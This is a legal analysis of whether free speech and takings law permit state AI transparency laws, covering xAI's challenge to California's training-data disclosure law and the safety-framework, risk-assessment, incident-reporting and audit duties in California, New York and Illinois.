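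Both sides probably exaggerate the consequences. Courts would still apply Central Hudson to a commercial disclosure requirement that doesn't qualify for Zauderer, and Oregon passed that test without any proof that its law would change prices. Nutrition labels would very likely pass too. States would have to justify each rule, sometimes with evidence, so they would face more lawsuits and lose some warnings based on uncertain science. Securities law also has some separate protection, because the Supreme Court has long assumed that the government may regulate information about securities without violating the First Amendment. California's climate laws did not get that protection. According to Mondaq, the trial judge held that they were not part of a system like securities regulation because they cover private companies as well as public ones.

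A narrower definition of commercial speech would do far more damage to disclosure laws, because it would subject them to strict scrutiny. If every request for a prediction or a business judgment is noncommercial, as the treatment of SB 261 suggests, the requirement to include a risk section in annual reports looks vulnerable unless courts do treat securities differently.

### Outside the Ninth Circuit

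Other federal appeals courts have often been more willing to apply Zauderer. The Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, applied it in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023) to a rule that made public companies give their reasons for buying back their own shares. The court treated those reasons as factual and uncontroversial, whereas Judge Bea would presumably have called them opinions. The court still found fault with the rule on other grounds. In *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2024), it upheld graphic warnings on cigarette packs under Zauderer. But in *Book People v. Wong* (2024), it blocked a Texas law that made booksellers rate the sexual content of books they sold to schools, because it saw the ratings as contestable judgments.

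The D.C. Circuit has read *Zauderer* both broadly and narrowly. In *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014), which concerned country-of-origin labels for meat, a majority of the full court held that *Zauderer* covers disclosures required for reasons other than preventing deception. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a panel limited *Zauderer* to advertising and labels at the point of sale. It held that companies could not be forced to say that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a reference to minerals that fund war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, arguing that a statement should not get more protection in a yearly report than on every package, and the majority in *Stolfi* quoted him with approval.

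Challenges to the New York and Illinois frontier laws would go to still other circuits. In *New York State Restaurant Association v. New York City Board of Health* (2009), the Second Circuit upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts. It applied Zauderer even though the rule aimed to reduce obesity rather than prevent deception. But it had earlier ruled against Vermont in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), a challenge to a law requiring dairies to label milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Vermont did not claim that the hormone was dangerous, and the court held that consumers' curiosity was not a substantial state interest. New York would have a better reason for its AI law than consumers' curiosity.

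The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, has a precedent more like *X Corp.* Illinois required shops to put an "18" sticker on video games that met the state's definition of "sexually explicit". In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the court held that the sticker conveyed a subjective and controversial opinion, applied strict scrutiny and struck the requirement down. It contrasted the sticker with a rule that made manufacturers disclose the mercury in their light bulbs, a fact anyone with the right instrument could check.

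## What have courts said so far about California's training-data disclosure law?

The main test of these rules on an AI company is *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, xAI's challenge to AB 2013. In March 2026 a trial judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to the newsletter Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The trial judge has paused his proceedings in the meantime. No court has decided whether AB 2013 is constitutional, and developers must still obey it.

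### The complaint

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in the federal court for the Central District of California on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. In its complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, it called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI claims that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

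In its free-speech challenge, xAI argued that *Zauderer* should apply only to laws against deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. It also argued that AB 2013 discriminates by content because it exempts some systems used for security, aviation and defense. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) finds the second argument weak because an exemption for aircraft software does not obviously favor anyone's opinions.

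OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries and did not sue. xAI also posted one, but this did not end the dispute because a developer must post a new summary for each new model or substantial update. AB 2013 has no penalty clause, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to do so.

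### Judge Bernal's order

In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, xAI asked Judge Jesus Bernal to stop Bonta from enforcing the law during the lawsuit. He heard the motion on February 23 and denied it on March 4. The law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy published long extracts from his order in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*.

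Bernal first held that the summaries are probably commercial speech under the Ninth Circuit's broader test, because people can use them to choose between models. For instance, someone might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on its answers.

xAI said that California's real aim was political, and that the state hoped to change Grok's answers by exposing the data behind them. It cited a phrase from the debate over the bill about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal replied that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from a legislator or the statute. Some people may well avoid a model because they think its data are slanted, he added, but customers are entitled to choose on that basis.

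His point about the phrase is weaker than it looks, because legislative staff also wrote that transparency about training data "helps identify and mitigate biases", in an analysis quoted by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports the law. Bernal had a better answer in the text of AB 2013, which gives officials no power to regulate a model because of its data. The law also doesn't require developers to report on bias, as Sokhansanj points out.

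Bernal then applied *Central Hudson*, the harder of the two commercial-speech tests for the state to meet. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, as the other test, *Zauderer*, requires. But he did not apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used it except for misleading advertising, and AB 2013 has little to do with advertising.

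This choice is hard to reconcile with *CTIA v. Berkeley*, which extended *Zauderer* beyond deception and is binding on trial judges in California. The choice mattered because Bernal never found that AB 2013 passes the harder test.

He found only that xAI had not shown that the law would probably fail. He thought it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he left three questions for later:

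- whether high-level summaries are much help with important decisions;
- whether the law is more extensive than it needs to be;
- whether California has any interest beyond transparency for its own sake, since consumer curiosity alone is generally not enough.

The first two questions are awkward for California. Its lawyers say the burden is light because developers only have to describe their data in general terms, but a very general description may not tell consumers much. OpenAI's summary, as Popular AI describes it, sorts the data for all the company's systems into broad sources, including public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. That would be little help to someone choosing between two chatbots if the other company's list looked much the same. If California demanded more detail, the summaries would be more useful, but they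 would also cost more to prepare and might reveal secrets.

On vagueness, Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" is not perfectly clear by itself, but the statute follows it with a precise list of twelve topics. xAI objected that the law does not define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal replied that xAI had used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty and had not claimed that the term was ambiguous in the industry. xAI also argued that developers cannot know what else they must include because the list is open-ended. Bernal answered that the Ninth Circuit has upheld standards with no list of factors at all, so an incomplete list is probably clear enough.

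Bernal was less certain about one complaint. The statute sometimes refers to data used to "train" a system and sometimes to data used in its "development", which could cover more data. He said he would need evidence of what the legislature intended and how the industry uses these words to work out what they mean.

The summaries that other developers posted help the state on this claim because they suggest that a company can read the statute and write a summary. But they are not conclusive. Sokhansanj found OpenAI's summary particularly general, and as of January 2026 the attorney general had not issued guidance on how much detail is enough. If companies with good lawyers interpret "high-level" very differently, xAI can argue that nobody knows what the term means.

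### How firm was the state's win?

Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that the California Department of Justice celebrated a "key win". MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) emphasizes Bernal's remark that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

The remark is in the order, but MLex's quotation stops before the words "under *Central Hudson*". Bernal was discussing only the speech claim, and only under the test he had chosen. In the next sentence he said that xAI had not shown a likelihood of success, and then that he had too little information to find one. So the state won the motion, but xAI could still win the case with better evidence. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal criticizing the company's "generalizations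 and hypotheticals" about the industry, which suggests he wanted more specific evidence.

His reasoning is open to an objection. Under *Central Hudson* the state must justify its law, and the Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that a party with the burden of proof at trial also carries it at the preliminary injunction stage. If the record was too thin to show whether the summaries help consumers, that arguably should have counted against California. The objection would not apply if the Ninth Circuit used *Zauderer*, because the state could then win without much evidence.

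### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. It asked for strict scrutiny, on the ground that the summaries are not commercial speech. The state replied in July that facts that help people choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech", a line quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

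A week later, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed a brief supporting the state, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups. They responded to each of xAI's main arguments.

xAI relied on the traditional definition of commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction. The coalition pointed out that in the Supreme Court opinion xAI quoted, *United Foods*, the justices wrote that commercial speech is "usually" defined that way. The Ninth Circuit has used a broader definition for years, so xAI is unlikely to win this point before a panel of three judges, who are bound by the circuit's earlier decisions.

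The company also said it had no economic motive to publish the summaries. The same is true of most compelled disclosures, such as a food company's disclosure of saturated fat, and the Ninth Circuit said in *Stolfi* that such disclosures can still be commercial speech.

xAI was on better ground when it distinguished *Stolfi* itself. Oregon's drug makers reported to an agency, whereas AB 2013 makes a developer publish on its own website. The coalition replied that Oregon's agency then posted the reports online. The difference is still worth something to xAI, because the Supreme Court preferred publication by the state in *Riley*. But AB 2013 lets developers choose their own words and add whatever explanation they like, so they have little reason to fear that readers will mistake the state's message for theirs.

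xAI's best argument concerns two of the twelve topics. A developer must explain how its datasets further the system's intended purpose, and why it cleaned or modified the data. xAI compared this with *X Corp.*, in which California had made social media companies reveal their opinions about hate speech and disinformation. The coalition answered that there is no controversy about why developers clean data. Usually there isn't, since much of the work consists of removing duplicates and broken text. But a developer might also remove material that it considers hateful or politically slanted, and its explanation would then resemble the content policies in *X Corp.* This is a good reason to protect a developer from having to defend such a choice. It is a poor reason to block the other ten topics, which cover matters such as the size of the datasets and the dates of collection.

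The coalition also tried to supply the evidence that Bernal found lacking. It said financial advisers need to know whether a model was trained on inside information, and companies in regulated industries need to know whether using a model could make them liable for copyright or privacy violations. It cited Stanford's 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that developers disclose least about inputs such as training data and computing power. As an example of bias that isn't political, it described a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes, which would predict weekend traffic badly.

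These examples show that buyers care about training data, but not that the summaries would tell them what they need. A bank worried about inside information would need to know much more than whether a developer used "third-party" data. The coalition's argument about child sexual abuse material has the same weakness. Researchers have found such images in several well-known training datasets, so a parent could learn something from a summary that named one of them, but not from one that referred only to public internet data.

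The coalition wanted the court to use *Zauderer*, and it is right that *CTIA* supports this. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, also asked for a relaxed standard. It argued that such laws help people make informed decisions as citizens as well as consumers (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). It asked the court to affirm Bernal's ruling on the speech claim and took no position on the other claims (Knight Institute, *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*).

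### The argument in November

The three judges who heard the case on November 18 appeared skeptical of xAI's position, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They cited the circuit's recent decisions on drug prices and climate disclosures. The climate decision, *Sanchez*, was issued nine days before the hearing and ruled only partly in California's favor.

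Judge Danielle Forrest also asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which cites a Reuters report. xAI had been raising the same concern for months, and argued in a March 26, 2026 brief to the Supreme Court in the *Stolfi* case that the Ninth Circuit's approach has "no limiting principle".

That is an exaggeration, because the Ninth Circuit limited compelled opinions in *X Corp.*, and in *Sanchez* it limited compelled disclosure of facts too remote from a company's own business. AB 2013 fits within both limits fairly well. Most of its topics are factual, and training data shape the product that people use, whereas a supplier's emissions usually do not affect the product.

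Still, neither limit is precise. Customers might also want to know what a developer pays its engineers or which experiments failed, and a state could call either useful for judging a model. AB 2013 makes Forrest's question harder to answer because its list of topics is open-ended. The court could reduce the problem by reading the statute to require only the twelve topics it lists, or the attorney general could announce that he will not ask for more.

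Skeptical questions often precede a loss, but judges also use them to test arguments they end up accepting. A panel worried about limits could rule for California and still write an opinion that makes the next disclosure law harder to defend.

### What a ruling would mean for other disclosure duties

California's best outcome would be a decision that AB 2013 passes *Zauderer*. States could then require developers to publish plain facts about their models without proving that publication changes anyone's behavior. Such a ruling would help most with disclosures like those in AB 2013, and less with a developer's predictions about catastrophic risk, which a court might not consider factual.

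If the panel affirmed under *Central Hudson*, AB 2013 would stay in force, but other states would have a harder time with similar laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that even this intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis for suing and might delay legislation. States would be wise to collect evidence before they legislate, for example by asking business customers which facts about a model affect their purchases.

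The panel could also rule narrowly, holding that Bernal was entitled to deny the injunction on the evidence he had and sending the case back for a trial on the questions he left open. That would settle almost nothing for SB 53 or the New York and Illinois laws.

A broad ruling for xAI that limited commercial speech to proposals of a sale would be far more disruptive. Sokhansanj expects such a ruling to threaten financial, environmental and health disclosures as well as AI laws. This panel is unlikely to issue one, since it would conflict with *Stolfi* and *CTIA*. xAI would probably need a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court to overrule those decisions. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer on the coalition's brief, told Transformer that the case could shape every later AI regulation, but he expects the courts to side with California.

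xAI could also win narrowly. A ruling that "high-level summary" is too vague would not carry over to laws that use different terms. A ruling on trade secrets would do less damage to SB 53, which allows developers to redact them. And since xAI wants an order that protects only itself, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to publish their summaries.

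## Would safety frameworks, evaluation reports and audits survive a free speech challenge?

Most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require would probably survive a free speech challenge. The duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk is the most vulnerable requirement, because a court could treat the assessment as an opinion that the state forced the developer to give.

Developers do not appear to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 yet. The law firm Akerman, writing shortly before Illinois's governor signed SB 315, expected constitutional challenges but thought courts unlikely to engage seriously with the law before mid-to-late 2027. Transformer's article on the legal threat to all three laws discusses only one suit, xAI's against AB 2013. Neither source mentions a suit against any of the three, though someone may have filed one since. The closest precedents therefore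 come from other industries, and they differ between the Ninth Circuit (California) and the Second (New York) and Seventh (Illinois).

### The developer's own framework

California lost *X Corp. v. Bonta*, but the case helps the state defend the duty to publish a framework because the Ninth Circuit indicated that the state could make companies disclose their existing policies. According to the California Legislature's findings, publishing a framework was already "an industry best practice" among the major AI developers before SB 53 required it.

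A challenger would cite *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, in which the same court blocked a requirement that companies publish how they respond to climate risk. The challenger could add that SB 53 requires more than publishing existing policies, since a developer without a framework has to write one on ten topics that the state chose.

*X Corp.* is the closer precedent. The developer sets its own danger thresholds, picks its own precautions, and can state in the framework that it considers a catastrophe very unlikely. Akerman reaches a similar conclusion, reasoning that nobody seems to dispute the importance of having a policy on these risks. That is a fair defense of the framework but a weaker one of the risk assessments, because people do dispute how large the risks are.

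Two details make the framework duty somewhat harder to defend. The New York State Senate's version requires a developer to describe its approach "in detail", so New York could penalize a summary that California would accept. All three laws also require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, so a company that dropped a promise to delay risky releases would have to explain why in public. The judges in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-price case, disagreed about whether a state can demand such reasons. A developer could usually satisfy the requirement with one sentence, for example by saying that a better test had replaced an old one.

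### Evaluation results under three tests

Suppose a developer's framework defines a model as dangerous if it completes more than 50 of 100 simulated break-ins into computer networks. A new model completes 38. The developer must summarize this result in the transparency report it publishes by the release date.

The state would compare the result to a calorie count, which the Second Circuit let New York City require in *New York State Restaurant Association*. The developer would compare it to the cancer warning for glyphosate, which the Ninth Circuit blocked because scientists disagreed about the danger. The calorie count is closer, because anyone with the same test and the same model could check the figure of 38, and the developer can add that it thinks the test exaggerates the danger. The glyphosate warning stated a conclusion that the sellers rejected.

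Even so, the result of a lawsuit could depend on which test the judge applied.

Under **Zauderer**, the state would almost certainly win. The figure is factual and nobody disputes the count, even if people disagree about what it means. The burden is small because the developer has already run the test and can include the result in the "system card", the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. The state would need to show only that publication is reasonably connected to its aims, not that it works.

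Under **Central Hudson**, California would probably win, but it would have to choose its aims carefully. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes transparency as "the means of ensuring safety and accountability". If the state relied on safety alone, a judge could ask for evidence that publishing test scores makes models safer, and little exists. Oregon avoided this problem by promising better-informed buyers instead of lower prices. California could similarly argue that businesses need the results to choose a model and that outside researchers need them to find errors in the tests. SB 53's findings support this argument because they mention consumer protection, competition and public trust as well as catastrophe. They also record that not all developers were reporting consistently, which helps explain why California did not rely on voluntary disclosure.

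Under **strict scrutiny**, the state would probably lose. Preventing mass death is a compelling interest, but confidential reporting is an obvious less restrictive alternative. The Office of Emergency Services could publish its own digest of the results, just as it must publish anonymized information about safety incidents every year from 2027. California could reply that a few officials cannot replace hundreds of outside experts, but a court might not accept that only publication works.

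The compute threshold would also be harder to defend under strict scrutiny. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state had not proved that the games caused harm, and the law did not cover other violent media. A developer could similarly point out that SB 53 does not cover capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

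### Is a catastrophic-risk assessment an opinion?

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The most threatening precedent is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to mandatory child-risk reports because California was making businesses give opinions on a disputed question. Both laws require a company to consider how a new product might hurt people and write down its conclusions. SB 53 is more intrusive in one way, because its summaries must be made public, while the child-risk reports went only to the attorney general.

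A developer can argue that the state is making it take a position on a contested danger. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the California Legislature itself wrote only that "there is concern" about such capabilities. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds, so any assessment is partly a guess. *Sanchez* held that California could not compel predictive and subjective judgments about climate risk. Even a developer that considers AI catastrophe far-fetched must publish an assessment of it under the state's heading. Critics will call the developer complacent if it reports a low risk and ask why it released the model if it reports a high one.

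The state can answer that the developer is describing the physical hazards of its own product, as other industries must. Drug labels list serious side effects. Chemical manufacturers have to classify the hazards of their products and inform the workplaces that use them. The closest example is the Environmental Protection Agency's risk management program, under which a plant that stores a large amount of a toxic gas such as chlorine must model its worst possible leak and estimate how many people live within reach. This is also a prediction about a disaster that will probably never happen, but few people would call it a political opinion.

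*NetChoice v. Bonta* itself gives the state some support. The court objected to California's requirement that businesses assess the risk of children seeing disfavored speech, but it wrote that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk from a service might be unobjectionable.

The chemical plant is therefore the closer comparison on subject matter, since a nerve gas attack is not disfavored speech. But a model can create a catastrophic risk by giving a user expert-level help with a weapon, and then the danger lies in the words it produces. A developer could argue that the state is again making a company predict which words will do harm. The three laws reduce this problem by excluding information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form. The other catastrophic risks they cover, such as a cyberattack without human oversight or a model's escape from control, come from what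 a model does.

The developer has the better argument about the form of the assessment. Chlorine spreads according to known physics, and the federal rules specify much of the calculation, whereas AI developers have no agreed way to turn test scores into a probability of disaster. Chemical companies have also complied for decades without a court ruling that their reports are consistent with the First Amendment. *Sanchez* is therefore a bigger threat to this provision than *NetChoice*. California can best distinguish *Sanchez* by arguing that SB 53 concerns a particular model that customers can use, like the drugs in *Stolfi*, while the climate-risk reports covered a company's whole business.

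The developer could respond that customers are not the likely victims. Someone who pays for a chatbot to draft emails has little personal reason to ask whether a stranger could use it to design a virus, so the assessment may have too little to do with the sale to count as commercial speech. New York can defend its assessments against this argument more easily than California because of a Second Circuit precedent. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the court applied *Zauderer* and upheld Vermont's labeling requirement for lamps containing mercury, even though the labels were meant to keep mercury out of the environment rather than to protect the buyer.

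The outcome would also depend heavily on how a court read the statutes. They require a summary of assessments made under the developer's own framework, but not a probability or an overall verdict. A company could describe which tests it ran, what thresholds it used and what it decided to do, all of which are historical facts under *Stolfi*. That argument has limits, because a lawyer can restate any opinion as the fact that somebody holds it. By that reasoning, social media companies' views on hate speech would also have counted as facts. A duty confined to tests, thresholds and decisions would probably survive. If an attorney general insisted that a developer also say how dangerous its model is, a court might well refuse to enforce the demand.

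### Reports that the public does not see

Incident notices and summaries of internal-use risk go only to government bodies. An incident notice gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description. California's form also covers whether the model was in internal use.

The state would rely on the earlier cases about reports to agencies: *Riley*, *Full Value Advisors* and *Sindel*, which concerned a tax form. A confidential report does not damage a company's reputation with its customers, and nobody mistakes it for something the company wanted to say publicly.

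The main precedent for a developer is again *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which held that reports are not exempt from free speech review just because the government would keep them secret. Another is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. The Court found that the rule discouraged people from joining together for a cause, while the state hardly used the lists in its investigations. California had also accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online.

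Incident notices are much closer to the tax form. They report events, such as a death that a stolen model led to, rather than opinions, and companies routinely report workplace injuries and chemical spills. Some incidents call for judgment, but taxpayers also have to apply legal terms to their own affairs. The donor case should not matter much, since an incident report does not reveal anyone's political associations, but the case does suggest that states should keep the reports secure and use them.

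The summaries of internal-use risk are more vulnerable to challenge, because they can contain the same kinds of predictions as the published assessments. Confidentiality also makes them harder to defend as commercial speech. Oregon's price reports counted as commercial speech largely because buyers could use them to negotiate, but customers will never see a confidential summary. If the Ninth Circuit followed *NetChoice* and asked first whether the speech was commercial, the state could face strict scrutiny for a duty that burdens speech less than publication does. Following Judge Koh's nonbinding discussion of agency reports in *Stolfi* would avoid this odd result.

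Even under strict scrutiny, a confidential report is easier to defend than a public one, because the challenger cannot propose confidentiality as the less restrictive alternative. Child-safety officials could encourage content filters instead of demanding reports, but a state has no comparable way to learn what a company's unreleased models are doing inside the company's data center.

New York's new office could make some of this information public, because it may also consider requiring companies to publish "post-critical safety incident information". If it required them to publish accounts of incidents, the state could no longer rely on the cases about reports to agencies and would have to defend the accounts as commercial speech.

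### The independent audit

Only some of the requirements in Illinois's audit duty involve the developer's speech. Hiring an auditor is conduct, like hiring a safety inspector. The auditor then writes a report in its own words. The developer speaks only when it publishes the redacted report and a summary. No court appears to have decided whether a state can make an AI company do this.

The closest precedent for a challenger is *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986). California ordered a utility to include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. The Supreme Court held that this violated the First Amendment because the state was forcing the company to spread an opponent's views. An AI developer could similarly object to having to publish someone else's criticism on its own website.

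Illinois would point to financial audits. Public companies must publish an outside auditor's opinion on their accounts, and since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, many have also had to publish one on their internal controls, which SB 315's auditor must assess too. The comparison is imperfect because courts give securities law some separate protection. But a federal rule on minerals from war zones also required audits of some companies' supply chain reports. The manufacturers' association that won *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* objected on free speech grounds to the label the rule required, but not to the audits.

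The financial audit is a closer precedent than the consumer group's newsletter. The developer chooses the auditor, and the audit report covers only the developer's compliance, whereas the consumer group could write about anything it liked in its newsletter. Readers can see who wrote the audit report, and the developer can post a reply beside it.

The findings are less clearly factual. Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, the auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe material deviations and recommend any improvements. The developer cannot redact a criticism merely because it disagrees. According to Akerman, TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that this would mean "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. If the Seventh Circuit agreed, it could treat the report like the "18" sticker on video games, which it struck down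 as a subjective opinion in *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich*.

Most of an audit can be objective. If a framework promises a test before each release, the auditor can check whether the company ran it. But the audit covers the whole section of the act on frameworks and transparency, including its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor might therefore have to decide whether its client had misled the public, and the client would have to publish the answer. A court could reasonably object to this part even if it accepted the rest of the audit.

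The state's position may improve before the first audits in 2028. The Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that Illinois lacked standards and qualified evaluators, and urged it to follow Virginia and Connecticut, which ordered studies first. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that an auditing industry was developing, including large international accounting firms. If auditors agree on common methods, their findings will look more like measurements and less like opinions. If two firms could still reach opposite conclusions about the same company, a developer will have good evidence that the state is making it publish an opinion.

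### False statements and broken promises

The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is easy to defend when a developer lies about test results on its sales page, because misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection. California's courts define commercial speech broadly for this purpose. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's supreme court held, four to three, that Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions in the factories that made its shoes were commercial speech. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling on the issue.

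A developer would cite *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honors such as the Medal of Honor. The Court rejected the idea that false statements are always unprotected. The case would be of little help in defending a false safety claim that helps sell a product, but more useful in defending what an executive says in an opinion article or a television debate. The ban on misleading statements covers those remarks too, because it is not limited to advertisements or required documents. It also applies to companies that exaggerate the danger.

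The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith removes much of the problem, but a sincere executive could still be liable if a court found the statement unreasonable. The Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a securities case, suggests a sensible limit. It held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. Under that rule, a developer could say it believes its model is safe, but not if it concealed a test the model had failed. The ban would very likely survive a facial challenge, and a court could protect contributions to public debate case by case.

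A developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own framework. The state's closest precedent is *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), in which two newspapers promised a source anonymity and then printed his name. The Supreme Court let him seek damages because the newspapers had chosen to make the promise. A developer could answer that it had no such choice, since the law requires a framework. It could also argue that a promise to block certain answers turns it into a censor for the state, as in *NetChoice*. But *Cohen* fits better than *NetChoice* because the developer decides what to promise and can change its framework if it explains the change. Many promises in a framework also concern matters such as computer security that have nothing to do with speech.

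### Drafting a safer law

Legislators can reduce the risk by asking for facts instead of judgments. Sokhansanj and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, also advise them to connect each disclosure to a product and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. They consider a list of training-data sources easier to defend than an assessment of bias. A legislature could similarly replace "assessments of catastrophic risks" with a list of the tests a developer ran, the scores, the thresholds, the testers and the precautions that followed. The public would learn nearly as much, and the state would have a far stronger argument that the disclosure was factual.

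Letting developers use their own definitions helps for the same reason, because each company then describes its own policy rather than the state's. But nobody can easily compare two companies that define danger differently, and a company can choose a threshold that its models will never reach. Legislators who want comparable figures could specify a measurement, such as the score on a named test, without dictating what a developer must conclude from it.

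Other material can go to a regulator, which can publish its own summary. This suits predictions and incident details, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the evidence. Redaction makes public disclosure less burdensome and also protects developers' property. It does not solve the problem of compelled opinion, because a developer may redact a trade secret but not a statement it would rather not make.

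A severability clause limits how much of a law is lost when a court strikes down part of it. SB 53's clause preserves a provision's valid applications as well as the other provisions, and the RAISE Act's confines a ruling to the clause or sentence found invalid. The Illinois act also has severability provisions, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). If a court struck down the requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments, it would still have to decide whether the duty to publish "the results of those assessments" could stand alone. It probably could, because a developer would still carry out the assessments under its framework. Legislators could avoid this question by putting test results and judgments in separate subsections that each make sense alone.

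### How exposed is each provision?

The ratings below are analysis based on the precedents, not court rulings.

| Provision | Likely test | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a model, such as its release date and languages | Zauderer or Central Hudson | Very low |
| Publishing the developer's own framework | Central Hudson, perhaps Zauderer | Low; somewhat higher for the justification of changes |
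| Publishing evaluation results | Central Hudson, perhaps Zauderer | Low to moderate |
| Publishing assessments of catastrophic risk | Central Hudson if commercial, otherwise strict scrutiny | High in the Ninth Circuit, moderate in the Second and Seventh |
| Confidential incident notices | Lenient review of agency reports | Low |
| Confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Unsettled: lenient review or strict scrutiny | Moderate |
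| Hiring an independent auditor (Illinois) | Rational basis review | Very low |
| Publishing the audit report and a summary (Illinois) | Central Hudson, perhaps Zauderer | Moderate |
| Penalties for false or misleading statements | No protection for misleading commercial speech; stricter review for public debate | Low for the ban in general, higher for a penalty over an opinion article |
| Penalties for breaking the developer's own framework | Ordinary enforcement of a promise | Low |

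## Does forced disclosure of trade secrets take a developer's property?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and courts apply this rule to the states. A developer may need this protection when free speech law doesn't block a disclosure requirement. For example, a state has a good chance of compelling a developer to list the companies that sold it training data, because the list is plainly factual commercial speech, but a competitor could learn a lot from that list. In a takings case, the court decides whether the developer owned the information, whether the state took it, and whether the public should bear the loss.

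### How publication destroys a secret

American law generally treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't easily discover it, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The exact proportions of code, textbooks and web pages in a developer's training data might qualify, but the fact that the developer trains on public web pages would not, because everyone in the industry already assumes it.

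A patent owner publishes an invention and can still sue people who copy it. A trade secret owner can sue a thief, or an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but not a rival who discovers the secret independently. An owner who reveals the secret to people with no duty to keep it loses the property right. A confidential report to a regulator does not have this effect, so a reporting duty threatens trade secrets much less than a duty to disclose publicly.

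In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) argues that AI companies depend on secrecy more than most companies do. He contends that copyright does not cover model weights because a mathematical process, not a human author, produces them. Patents rarely help either, since much of the progress comes from better data and accumulated know-how rather than inventions a company could define in an application.

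### What the government promised Monsanto

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is the only case in which the Supreme Court has decided whether the government took a trade secret. To sell a pesticide, Monsanto had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit studies of its effects on health and the environment. The company said the studies had cost more than $23.6 million. EPA also used them to assess competitors' products, and Congress eventually allowed the agency to disclose them publicly. The Court held that the studies were Monsanto's property if state law protected them as trade secrets. Whether EPA had taken them depended on what the statute guaranteed when Monsanto submitted them.

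The Court held that Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted before October 1972, when the statute did not address whether EPA could disclose it. Pesticides had worried the public for years, the Court reasoned, so Monsanto should have expected that the government might one day decide to publish the data. Monsanto pointed to the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal business secrets without authority, but the Court found that this act did not guarantee companies confidentiality. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed because she thought the act did justify an expectation of secrecy.

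Between October 1972 and September 1978, the statute barred EPA from disclosing data that a company had marked as a trade secret. Monsanto had relied on that explicit promise, so breaking it could be a taking.

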